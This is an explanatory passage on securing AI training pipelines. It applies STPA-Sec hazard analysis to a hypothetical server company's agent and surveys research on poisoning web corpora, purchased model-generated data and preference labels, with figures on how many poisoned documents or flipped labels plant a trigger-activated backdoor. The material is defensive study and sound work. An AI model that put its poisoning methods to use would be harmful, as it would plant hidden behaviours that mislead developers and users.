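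Classes 1 and 2 explain why the manager might commit the UCA. For classes 3 and 4, the analyst assumes the manager acted correctly and looks for anything else that could produce the same result. Thomas applies all four classes to the Mars Polar Lander. The real accident belongs to class 2 because the computer received a false touchdown signal. Engines that shut down without a command would also have wrecked the craft.

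The analyst then asks what could cause each scenario, both when something fails and when every part works as specified. Thomas recommends looking for a solution while the scenarios are still broad and adding detail only if analysts find none. One solution for the file swap is to compare the file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the tested version's just before deployment. This check catches the wrong file however it got into the registry, unless the intruder can also change the evaluation team's records.

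If each of the company's six control actions had one UCA of each type, there would be 24 UCAs and 96 scenarios to begin with. That is a lot of writing for a small company, but a reviewer can easily see which scenarios are missing. Thomas reports that the procedure always found causes that people had overlooked, over eight years of use on systems including spacecraft, aircraft, cars and software. This is encouraging, although a second look with the older procedure might have found some of them too. Thomas also acknowledges that the new procedure takes longer to teach.

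### Categories made for machine learning

Two of the methods that extend STPA to machine learning also add their own categories of unsafe action. For PHASE, Rismani and colleagues sorted the UCAs from their case studies into three groups:

- Functional UCAs come from a malfunctioning controller, such as an insulin pump that releases too little insulin.
- UCAs from poor design decisions or misuse include a developer's choice of a safety-filter threshold that lets harmful images through.
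- UCAs from poor communication or coordination include cases where developers receive incomplete safety requirements or have too little time to meet them.

The groups describe causes, while STPA's four types describe the form of an action. UCA-2 could fall into any of the groups, because the release software might malfunction, the manager might set too low a pass mark, or the evaluation team's warning might never arrive. An attacker could cause each of these. The groups can help an analyst decide whom to interview, but they fit better in step four, after the analyst has written the UCA without its cause.

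Whether an event counts as a UCA depends on which components the analyst treats as controllers. Rismani and colleagues treat the insulin pump as a controller, so releasing too little insulin is a UCA. If an analyst modeled the pump as a device that only carries out the dosing program's orders, a correct order followed by too small a dose would be a scenario with no UCA.

Another weakness of PHASE's template for a UCA table is that it provides one context for all four types of UCA. In its example, a filter removes outliers from a dataset, and the only context given is that the data are for an algorithm that predicts reoffending. An analyst can't tell from this when removing outliers is unsafe. Promotion needs separate contexts, because UCA-2 requires a backdoored version and UCA-5 requires a sound one.

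Qi and colleagues' DeepSTPA keeps STPA's four types and adds four subtypes (wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed) under "given". These subtypes suit development because many control actions there involve something complicated, such as a dataset or a reward function. The faults in a dataset are hard to describe with "too much" and "too little", which work well for a brake command.

Qi and colleagues don't define the four labels individually, so applying them to promotion takes some interpretation. A wrong promotion could name the wrong version, an invalid one could lack a required signature, and an incomplete one could leave out the agent's safety settings. "Perturbed" is ambiguous about when the change happened, which matters for security. If someone altered the weights before the manager approved them, the promotion was unsafe and the company needs a better check before approval. If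 the change came afterwards, the promotion was safe and the company needs to protect the registry.

### Three ways to draw a poisoned document

Poisoned data are harder to place in the diagram than a swapped file. Suppose the data lead approves a public documentation site for the training corpus. An outsider edits one page so that following its advice on clearing a full disk would leave the server open to intruders. The company's crawler, a program that copies web pages, collects the page, and the next version of the agent learns from it. An analyst could draw this page as an attacker's control action, as false feedback or as a disturbance, and each choice leads to a different constraint.

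If the analyst draws the outsider's edit as a control action, the outsider becomes a second controller of the corpus, alongside the data lead. This fits Crombie and Byrne's list, which includes adversaries among the other controllers. The problem is then that the outsider lacks authority, and the constraint is that only people authorised by the company may decide what enters the corpus. Crawling the live site breaks this constraint because anyone who can edit the site can write to the corpus. The company could instead take a fixed copy of the site and admit only pages a named employee has approved.

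Under PHASE's rules, the page would be a sideways input, because it doesn't constrain anyone. This classification is less convincing for training data than for a memo between colleagues, since every training example affects the model's weights. A more practical objection is that the company can't constrain the outsider, so the analyst must still find someone inside the company to enforce the rule.

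*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates parts of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning. The tool treats each component as a place where an attacker could feed false data to a model in use. In the paper's example, an attacker alters readings sent from a glucose meter to a phone, and the model predicts the wrong insulin dose. The readings are supposed to describe the patient's condition, so altering them produces false feedback.

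In the documentation case, the data lead needs accurate feedback. The lead looks at samples from the site and concludes that its content is suitable. The resulting constraint is that the data lead must not admit a page without evidence about it from a source other than the site, such as a trial of the page's commands on a practice server. But the lead probably never saw the edited page. If so, the feedback was missing rather than false, and better detection of forged samples would not have helped.

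A disturbance is something outside the control loop that affects the controlled process. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a wet runway, on which an aircraft fails to slow down even though its brakes are on. If the analyst draws the page this way, the constraint applies to training, which must produce a safe agent even when some of the data are malicious. Let $D$ be the clean corpus, $A$ the training procedure and $k$ the number of malicious documents it must withstand. The constraint is that

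$$A(D\cup P)\ \text{contains no harmful behaviour for every set } P \text{ of at most } k \text{ documents.}$$

Here $k$ is at least 1. For accidental errors, it might be enough for training to work on most sets $P$, but an attacker can choose the worst one. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* similarly advises developers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and the data provider, and to learn to detect malicious entries and recover from them.

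Each constraint also has a different weakness. A rule about who may add pages fails if an authorised employee is careless or dishonest. Checking each page fails if the page's advice looks sound and causes harm only in circumstances the check did not cover. Tolerance to $k$ documents fails if an attacker can supply more than $k$.

The analyst can keep all three constraints by drawing the page as an input to the corpus and writing the UCA for the data lead: "The data lead admits a documentation site when outsiders can edit its pages (H-1)." Under Thomas's class 2, the analyst asks why the lead had no evidence about the edited page. Class 3 covers a page that changed after the lead approved the site but before the crawler visited. For class 4, the analyst examines the training run to ask why one bad page is enough to change the agent.

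## Poisoned training data from the web and outside suppliers

Whether one edited page on a documentation site is enough to change the server company's agent matters for CA-1, the data lead's decision to admit a data source, because it determines how much unchecked outside text the company can accept. How much of an outsider's text reaches the training run also matters.

### From a web page to the corpus

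To collect text from the web, developers usually start by crawling it and saving each page's HTML. Common Crawl, a public archive, publishes its crawls as snapshots, which are fixed copies that anyone can download. If a site's owner later corrects a page, the existing snapshot still contains the old version.

The developers' software then extracts the plain text, filters it and removes duplicates. Finally, the developers mix the remaining text with other sources in chosen proportions. If they repeat a trusted source several times in the mix, they also repeat any poisoned text in that source.

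Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive this process. They studied public comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they don't own. To avoid harming real sites, they edited saved copies of pages instead of posting comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comments, replaced comments with their own text, and ran the result through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The last column of the table gives their figures, each as a share of the pages that reached that step.

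| Step | What the curator sees | Pages that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and snapshot | Addresses, dates, page counts | 3.4% have comments |
| Text extraction | Plain text, with no mark of who wrote which part | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | Number of pages each rule removed | 28.8% |
| Language filter | A language score for each page | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | A quality score for each page | 47.1% |
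| Deduplication | Number of copies removed | No effect |
| Mixing | Each source's share of the corpus | Not measured |

Multiplying these shares gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments. For pages with comments, the chance is about 4 per cent.

The filters removed most of the planted text without identifying it as malicious. They passed 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments. Because the filters score whole pages, a planted comment can pass if the article above it is good enough. The data lead sees the same page-level scores and so may miss the few lines an attacker controls.

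Advertisements also put outsiders' text on a page, but Common Crawl saves the page before the advertisements load, so the planted text never reached the corpus. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed planted nonsense but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Their estimates come from one filtering pipeline and may overstate the risk, because some sites block automated posting in ways a saved page doesn't show.

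### Content that changes after approval

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) identified two other ways to poison training data. The first, which they call split-view poisoning, affects datasets that consist of image web addresses and captions. Maintainers often publish such lists because copyright, privacy or storage costs prevent them from distributing the images. Each user then downloads the images, sometimes years after the maintainer looked at them. If a site's domain name has lapsed in the meantime, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

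"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (Carlini et al., 2023) estimates that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets that contain links to hundreds of millions of images. To see whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought lapsed domains from ten of them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate local test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image in 60 per cent of trials.

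The second method, frontrunning, relies on the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, which followed a published schedule and copied articles in a predictable order. Editors reverse most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even after they reverse it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles this way, if Wikipedia did not block the accounts or limit how fast they could edit. For other languages the median was 8.2 per cent.

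In frontrunning, the data lead commits a UCA by admitting a snapshot that already contains the bad edit. Split-view poisoning can happen without any UCA, because the data lead approves sound images but the images downloaded are different.

Dataset maintainers responded mainly to the split-view problem. For six of the datasets, they added cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the images, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors have had time to correct it. They estimated that lengthening the review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

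Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in the CC3M dataset, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that had at least one changed image. The search would also have missed an attacker who broke into a site without buying its domain. Their results are therefore weak evidence that nobody had tried such an attack.

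### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because 0.1 per cent of a large corpus is a lot of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

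The attack trained models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

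The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard corpus of 12 billion tokens, and for the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned shares are

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}}=0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}}=0.00016\%.$$

On the smallest corpus, the half-size run with 6 billion tokens, the share is 0.007 per cent.

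A security constraint written as a percentage therefore fails as the corpus grows. If a developer limits unverified text to 0.001 per cent of all tokens, the smallest model's standard corpus can contain about 71 unverified documents of average length, fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. The largest model's corpus can contain about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needs. To keep the rule effective, the developer would have to lower the percentage every time the corpus grew, which amounts to limiting the number of documents.

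The result also shows that ordinary pretraining violates the constraint that training should tolerate any $k$ malicious documents when $k=250$. The failed attacks with 100 documents don't prove that the constraint holds at $k=100$, because it covers every possible set of 100 documents and Souly and colleagues tried only one attack design.

Graf and colleagues combined the figure of 250 documents with their own survival estimates. At a survival rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if the attacker skipped pages without comments. Both numbers are probably too low for this attack because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

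Souly and colleagues also tested their finding on a second behaviour, making the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. Putting more of them in each training step made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

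They also ran fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to what the server company does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The curve they fitted to these runs is

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an ASR of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The exact form means little, since many other curves would fit as well.

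The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch languages more than 80 per cent of the time, again over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its value, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

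Souly and colleagues note that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more data. They did not establish whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean data gradually weakened some of them. Their largest model was also small compared with current commercial systems.

### Replications and disputes in 2026

Later work partly confirms the finding. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in an agent built on Qwen3-4B, an open model. Whether the backdoor succeeded depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. This is a weaker test than Souly and colleagues', however, because the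 amount of clean data varied only fourfold rather than a hundredfold.

The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and a harder one can need far more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 2,500 documents made an agent run a malicious command on only 1.4 per cent of triggered prompts.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that contradicts the count rule. The experiments used fine-tuning data to give models a favourable attitude towards a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number.

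Both results may be right, because the planted behaviours differ. Souly and colleagues' backdoors depend on a trigger that clean examples never contain, so the model learns nothing from those examples about how to respond to the trigger. In this experiment, the attitude that Draganov and colleagues planted appeared without a trigger, so clean answers to similar questions could pull the model back towards its normal behaviour.

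The poisoned share of the training data also matters for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on corpora with different poisoned shares $\varepsilon$ and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly $C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it trains. They did not test backdoors. A developer therefore needs to limit both the number of unverified documents, to guard against triggered behaviour, and their share, to guard against a general loss of quality or a shift in attitude.

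### Training data generated by another model

The server company might also buy maintenance records that a supplier generated with a language model. The data lead can read a sample of these, but the sample may not reveal what a model trained on the records would learn.

Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and an open Qwen model, but it almost vanished when teacher and student came from different model families.

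Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They reproduced it in open models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. The effect was strongest at an intermediate size of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13 per cent when there was none. The rate before training was 9 per cent. They could not check the result for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

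The *Phantom Transfer* experiments are more worrying for a company buying data, because the attack used ordinary text and worked across model families. A teacher model with a hidden bias in favour of a target generated short answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed any answer that visibly favoured the target. Student models from several other families still acquired the bias when trained on the remaining answers. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models share associations between a subject and subtle patterns of wording, but they have not identified the patterns.

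None of the 11 defences the researchers tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. A language model given a full description of the attack and its target flagged fewer than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. Another defence used a different model to rewrite every answer in the data. GPT-4.1 trained on the rewritten data still named Ronald Reagan in 60 per cent of its answers about favourites, compared with 80 per cent when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. A classifier trained on the poisoned examples blocked the attack for one of four targets in a smaller model.

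In the main experiments, every training example came from the compromised teacher, which fits a dishonest supplier better than an attacker who slips a few pages into a web crawl. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong. Even so, a data lead who has read a sample and found it harmless has little evidence that the dataset is safe. The lead needs to know which model wrote the data, who ran that model and what instructions it received.

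### Constraints on admitting a source

The table applies the UCA types to the data lead's decision and continues the numbering used for promotion.

| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-6 | Withheld | The data lead does not admit current documentation when the agent knows only outdated software | H-4 | SC-6: The data lead must admit documentation for each supported version within a set time |
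| UCA-7 | Given | The data lead admits a source when outsiders can add more unreviewed documents than training can tolerate | H-1 | SC-7: The number of unreviewed outside documents in the corpus must stay below a fixed limit |
| UCA-8 | Given | The data lead admits model-generated data when its origin is unknown | H-1 | SC-8: The data lead must not admit such data without a verified record of the model, its operator and its instructions |
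| UCA-9 | Given too early | The data lead admits a snapshot before editors have had time to reverse malicious edits | H-1 | SC-9: The data lead must hold each snapshot for a set review period |
| UCA-10 | Kept up too long | The data lead keeps collecting from a site after an unknown party has taken over its domain | H-1 | SC-10: The data lead must suspend a source when its ownership changes |
| UCA-11 | Stopped too soon | The data lead drops a sound source after a false report of poisoning, with no replacement | H-4 | SC-11: The data lead must investigate a report before permanently removing a source |

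Split-view poisoning can occur without a UCA, so it needs one more constraint. SC-12 requires the corpus to contain exactly the content the data lead approved.

The earlier entry about admitting a site that outsiders can edit would rule out most of the web. UCA-7 refines it by limiting unreviewed documents, so the company can use an open site if somebody checks enough of its pages.

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on securing AI data. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends several measures that could enforce these constraints.

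Hashes are the best fit for SC-12. The guidance tells curators to publish a hash of each item and users to discard anything that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning but can also discard a lot of usable data. When Carlini and colleagues checked 2.9 million CC3M images that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Even a harmless change such as resizing breaks a hash. The server company can avoid this loss by storing its own copy of everything it approves and hashing those copies. The guidance also recommends keeping data in a signed, append-only database and aborting a training run if the database fails its check.

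A matching hash shows that content hasn't changed since the hash was first computed. If the page was already poisoned by then, the poisoned version will pass the check. The guidance notes a related problem with web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare against.

For crawled data, it suggests requiring consensus, such as accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes poisoning harder for an attacker who controls one site. The defense seems less effective against automated comments, since the attacker in Graf and colleagues' scenario already posts on thousands of sites.

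Limiting the sources is the most direct way to enforce SC-7. The company has to cap the total number of unreviewed documents, because an attacker with many accounts or sites can get around a cap on each one. Since 250 documents may be too many, a general web corpus can't meet such a cap. A company that fine-tunes on manuals from a few software makers can meet it, but should base the limit on the fine-tuning results, in which a few dozen poisoned examples were sometimes enough for an attack to succeed. The guidance similarly advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid it until better trust infrastructure exists.

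Graf and colleagues propose a milder measure, stripping comments from pages or filtering them separately. This would close the route they measured, and most developers would lose little by it. The server company would lose some useful material, because comments under a technical article sometimes give the correct fix when the article gets it wrong.

Filtering can support a source limit but can't replace it. If a filter catches 99 per cent of malicious documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must submit about 25,000. That may deter someone writing them by hand, but the filter doesn't cap the number that get through. In *Phantom Transfer*, the filters caught almost none of the poisoned data.

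The guidance also recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison. Results from Halder and colleagues support this for general quality, and results from Draganov and colleagues support it for untriggered attitudes. But the advice conflicts with Souly and colleagues' finding that, for triggered backdoors, a hundred times more clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A data lead who followed the advice by admitting more of the open web could even increase the risk, because each new site gives outsiders another place to plant poisoned text.

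For purchased data, the guidance suggests a formal certificate that the dataset contains no known compromised material. A supplier could truthfully sign this without ever having checked the data for such material. To enforce SC-8, the company's contract would have to require the supplier to provide the generation records and give the company the right to check them.

Even perfect control of CA-1 would cover only the data the company adds, not the web data used to train the open weights it imports.

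## Human labels and preference feedback as a control channel

When the data lead admits a documentation site, someone can at least read a sample of it, but the server company sees less of its preference labels (CA-2). An attacker among the supplier's annotators only has to pick the worse of two responses the model has already written, and doesn't have to write any harmful text.

### Why a label acts as a command

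When an annotator reads two responses and labels one as better, the training program uses that label as the definition of the better response and adjusts the model's weights to agree with it. A wrong label therefore changes the model, unlike a wrong measurement, which doesn't affect the thing measured. If a thermometer reads ten degrees too high, the room's temperature stays the same, and a second thermometer can expose the error.

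Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, made this precise for simplified models in which the log-odds between two responses depend linearly on the weights. Flipping one label changes the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the next weight update, by a fixed vector. The vector depends on how the two responses differ and not on what the model has learned so far. An attacker who knows the dataset can therefore look for pairs whose vectors add up to a desired change. The number of flips has to be at least

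$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta},$$

where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the honest data at the model the attacker wants, and $\beta$ is a training setting explained below. In other words, the harder the honest labels pull away from the attacker's target, the more labels the attacker must flip. In a full neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient, but the size of the shift changes as the model learns.

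An annotator's choice in a comparison acts as a command when the company uses it to train the model. If the company instead sets the comparison aside to test the finished model, the choice is feedback and belongs on an upward arrow in the control diagram.

### The preference loop

The first stage of preference training fits the reward model $r$ to the annotators' choices. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the training program reduces the Bradley-Terry loss

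$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

In the second stage, the reward model scores new responses from the policy, which is the language model that the developers want to improve. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

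$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's responses have moved from it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The reward model is therefore also a controller, and the policy is its controlled process. No person rates the responses in the second stage, so if the reward model incorrectly predicts what people prefer, it passes that error to the policy many thousands of times.

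Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model, using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Each logarithm takes the place of a reward, and the annotator's choice acts on the policy with nothing in between.

The scoring program on the company's practice servers uses no preference labels. For this reason, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) regard such rule-based rewards as essentially immune to preference poisoning in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. An attacker would have to target the scoring program instead.

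### One flipped pair, worked by hand

Suppose a customer's disk is full. Response A lists the largest files and asks before deleting any. Response B deletes the backups at once. The reward model currently gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is $\sigma(1-0)=0.73$.

For simplicity, this example treats the two rewards as numbers that training adjusts directly, with a step size of 1. If the annotator picks A, the update raises A's reward by $1-0.73=0.27$ and lowers B's by the same amount. If the annotator picks B, the update lowers A's reward by 0.73 and raises B's by the same amount.

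| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| After a correct label | 1.27 | −0.27 | 1.54 |
| After a flipped label | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |

Flipping the label shifts each reward by exactly 1 from where the correct label would put it, whatever the starting rewards. This is the fixed shift that Yang and colleagues describe. The flipped label moves the rewards almost three times as far as the correct label does, because the loss is steepest where the reward model's scores contradict the label. A wrong label therefore changes the rewards most when the model was right.

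At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the policy's odds of giving A over B equal the odds under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often and $\beta$ is 0.5, the policy gives A rather than B in 96 per cent of cases with the correct label and in 28 per cent with the flipped one.

Real updates are far smaller, and many other pairs also change the same weights. If annotators judge this pair many times and a share $q$ of their choices are wrong, the gap settles at $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. With 5 per cent wrong, the gap is 2.9 and still favours A. The attacker would have to make more than half of this pair's labels wrong to reverse the preference.

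A trigger changes these odds because honest annotators almost never write prompts that contain it, so the attacker supplies nearly all the comparisons in which it appears. An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the whole dataset can supply close to 100 per cent of the comparisons that train the model's response to the trigger.

### From the reward model to the policy

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment on this kind of attack. Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful response as better. The aim was a model that refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present. They reversed the preferences in random pairs from a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

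Flipping only 0.5 per cent of the pairs, or 212 comparisons, reduced the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73 to 43 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74 per cent, so a normal test would not have detected the corruption.

The backdoor appeared in the finished policy only when the attacker had flipped about 5 per cent of the pairs, ten times as many as were needed to corrupt the reward model. Three per cent was enough when training made two passes over the data or when the attacker targeted a single topic. In the second stage, the attacker can't choose or label the responses, and the policy has to happen to generate harmful ones before the corrupted reward model can reinforce them.

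The 5 per cent figure comes from a setting that helps the attacker, because both stages used the same prompts, including the triggers, and nobody checked the labels. Rando and Tramèr also note that the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the responses, and they suggest giving the two jobs to different people.

DPO has no second stage to slow the attack. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on DPO, using the same dataset and three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they flipped pairs at random, the attack needed 4 to 5 per cent of them, about the same as with PPO. They then trained a clean model, ranked the pairs by how strongly it preferred the chosen response, and flipped those at the top. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, triggered responses from a Llama 2 model scored 3.42 with 0.5 per cent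 selected flips and 3.43 with 4 per cent random flips.

The 0.5 per cent attack requires the whole dataset and a copy of the model, which an ordinary annotator lacks. An attacker could try to select pairs with a different model, but the most useful pairs differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 per cent of their top-ranked pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The result therefore applies more to an intruder or dishonest employee at the supplier than to a single annotator.

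Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25 per cent of the pairs, even when they selected them carefully. This fits the arithmetic above, since an attacker without a trigger competes with honest labels on every prompt.

More recently, Sanderson and colleagues flipped random preference pairs for newer models and found a wider gap between DPO and PPO. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters under DPO, flipping 1.5 per cent of pairs gave an attack success rate of 93 per cent, and flipping 2 per cent gave 100 per cent. Under PPO, flipping 5 per cent had almost no effect when only the preference data was poisoned, but it worked in larger models when the attacker had also poisoned the earlier fine-tuning data. Rando and Tramèr had succeeded at 5 per cent, but their main experiments also included the poisoned examples in the fine-tuning stage. They report that the attack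 also works when that stage is clean, so the disagreement is unresolved.

None of these percentages is a safe limit. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method that takes an existing set of label flips and looks for a smaller set that produces the same reward function. Experiments with random flips therefore tend to overstate how many labels a skilled attacker needs to flip.

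### Ratings from ordinary users

Many chatbots let users rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers may train later versions on the ratings. Users are then annotators whom nobody has hired or vetted. They can't edit the responses they rate, which might seem to limit the damage they can do.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction. The attacker words a request so that the model sometimes produces the desired falsehood, then approves the false responses and disapproves of the true ones. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 10 per cent of them malicious, using KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between pairs.

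In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model went from choosing the attacker's claim 5 per cent of the time to as much as 65 per cent. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The model wrote insecure code in 60 per cent of its answers to open-ended coding requests. When asked open-ended questions about the invented facts, it did not repeat them in its own words until 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, and then in only 16 per cent of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact. This is the worse outcome for the server company, because writing careless commands is a habit the model already has.

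Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. They tested only small open models and did not include whatever filters commercial developers apply to ratings.

Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion, because the attack worked less well with two passes over data with 3 per cent of labels flipped than with one pass at 5 per cent. But they didn't vary the size of the dataset, and repeating old pairs is different from adding new ones. A company that trains on user ratings would do better to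 limit how many ratings each person can contribute.

### Who issues labels now

Large developers buy much of their labelling from specialist vendors, which hire contractors. AFP reported that clients of Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, included OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, and that Meta had invested $14 billion in it. It also reported that most labellers are between 18 and 30 and live in low-wage countries, but that models increasingly need feedback from people with specialist knowledge.

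Raters may lack the knowledge to judge an answer or the time to apply it. In 2023, Fortune reported that contractors rated Google's chatbot on subjects they had no expertise in, such as medication doses, sometimes with three minutes per answer. Such labels contain honest errors, and labels flipped by an attacker are hard to distinguish from them.

Vendors have also lost control of who does the work. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a Scale AI programme that was supposed to employ experts to train Google's systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text copied from a chatbot, and many still got paid. The spammers wanted money, but an attacker could have exploited the same weakness.

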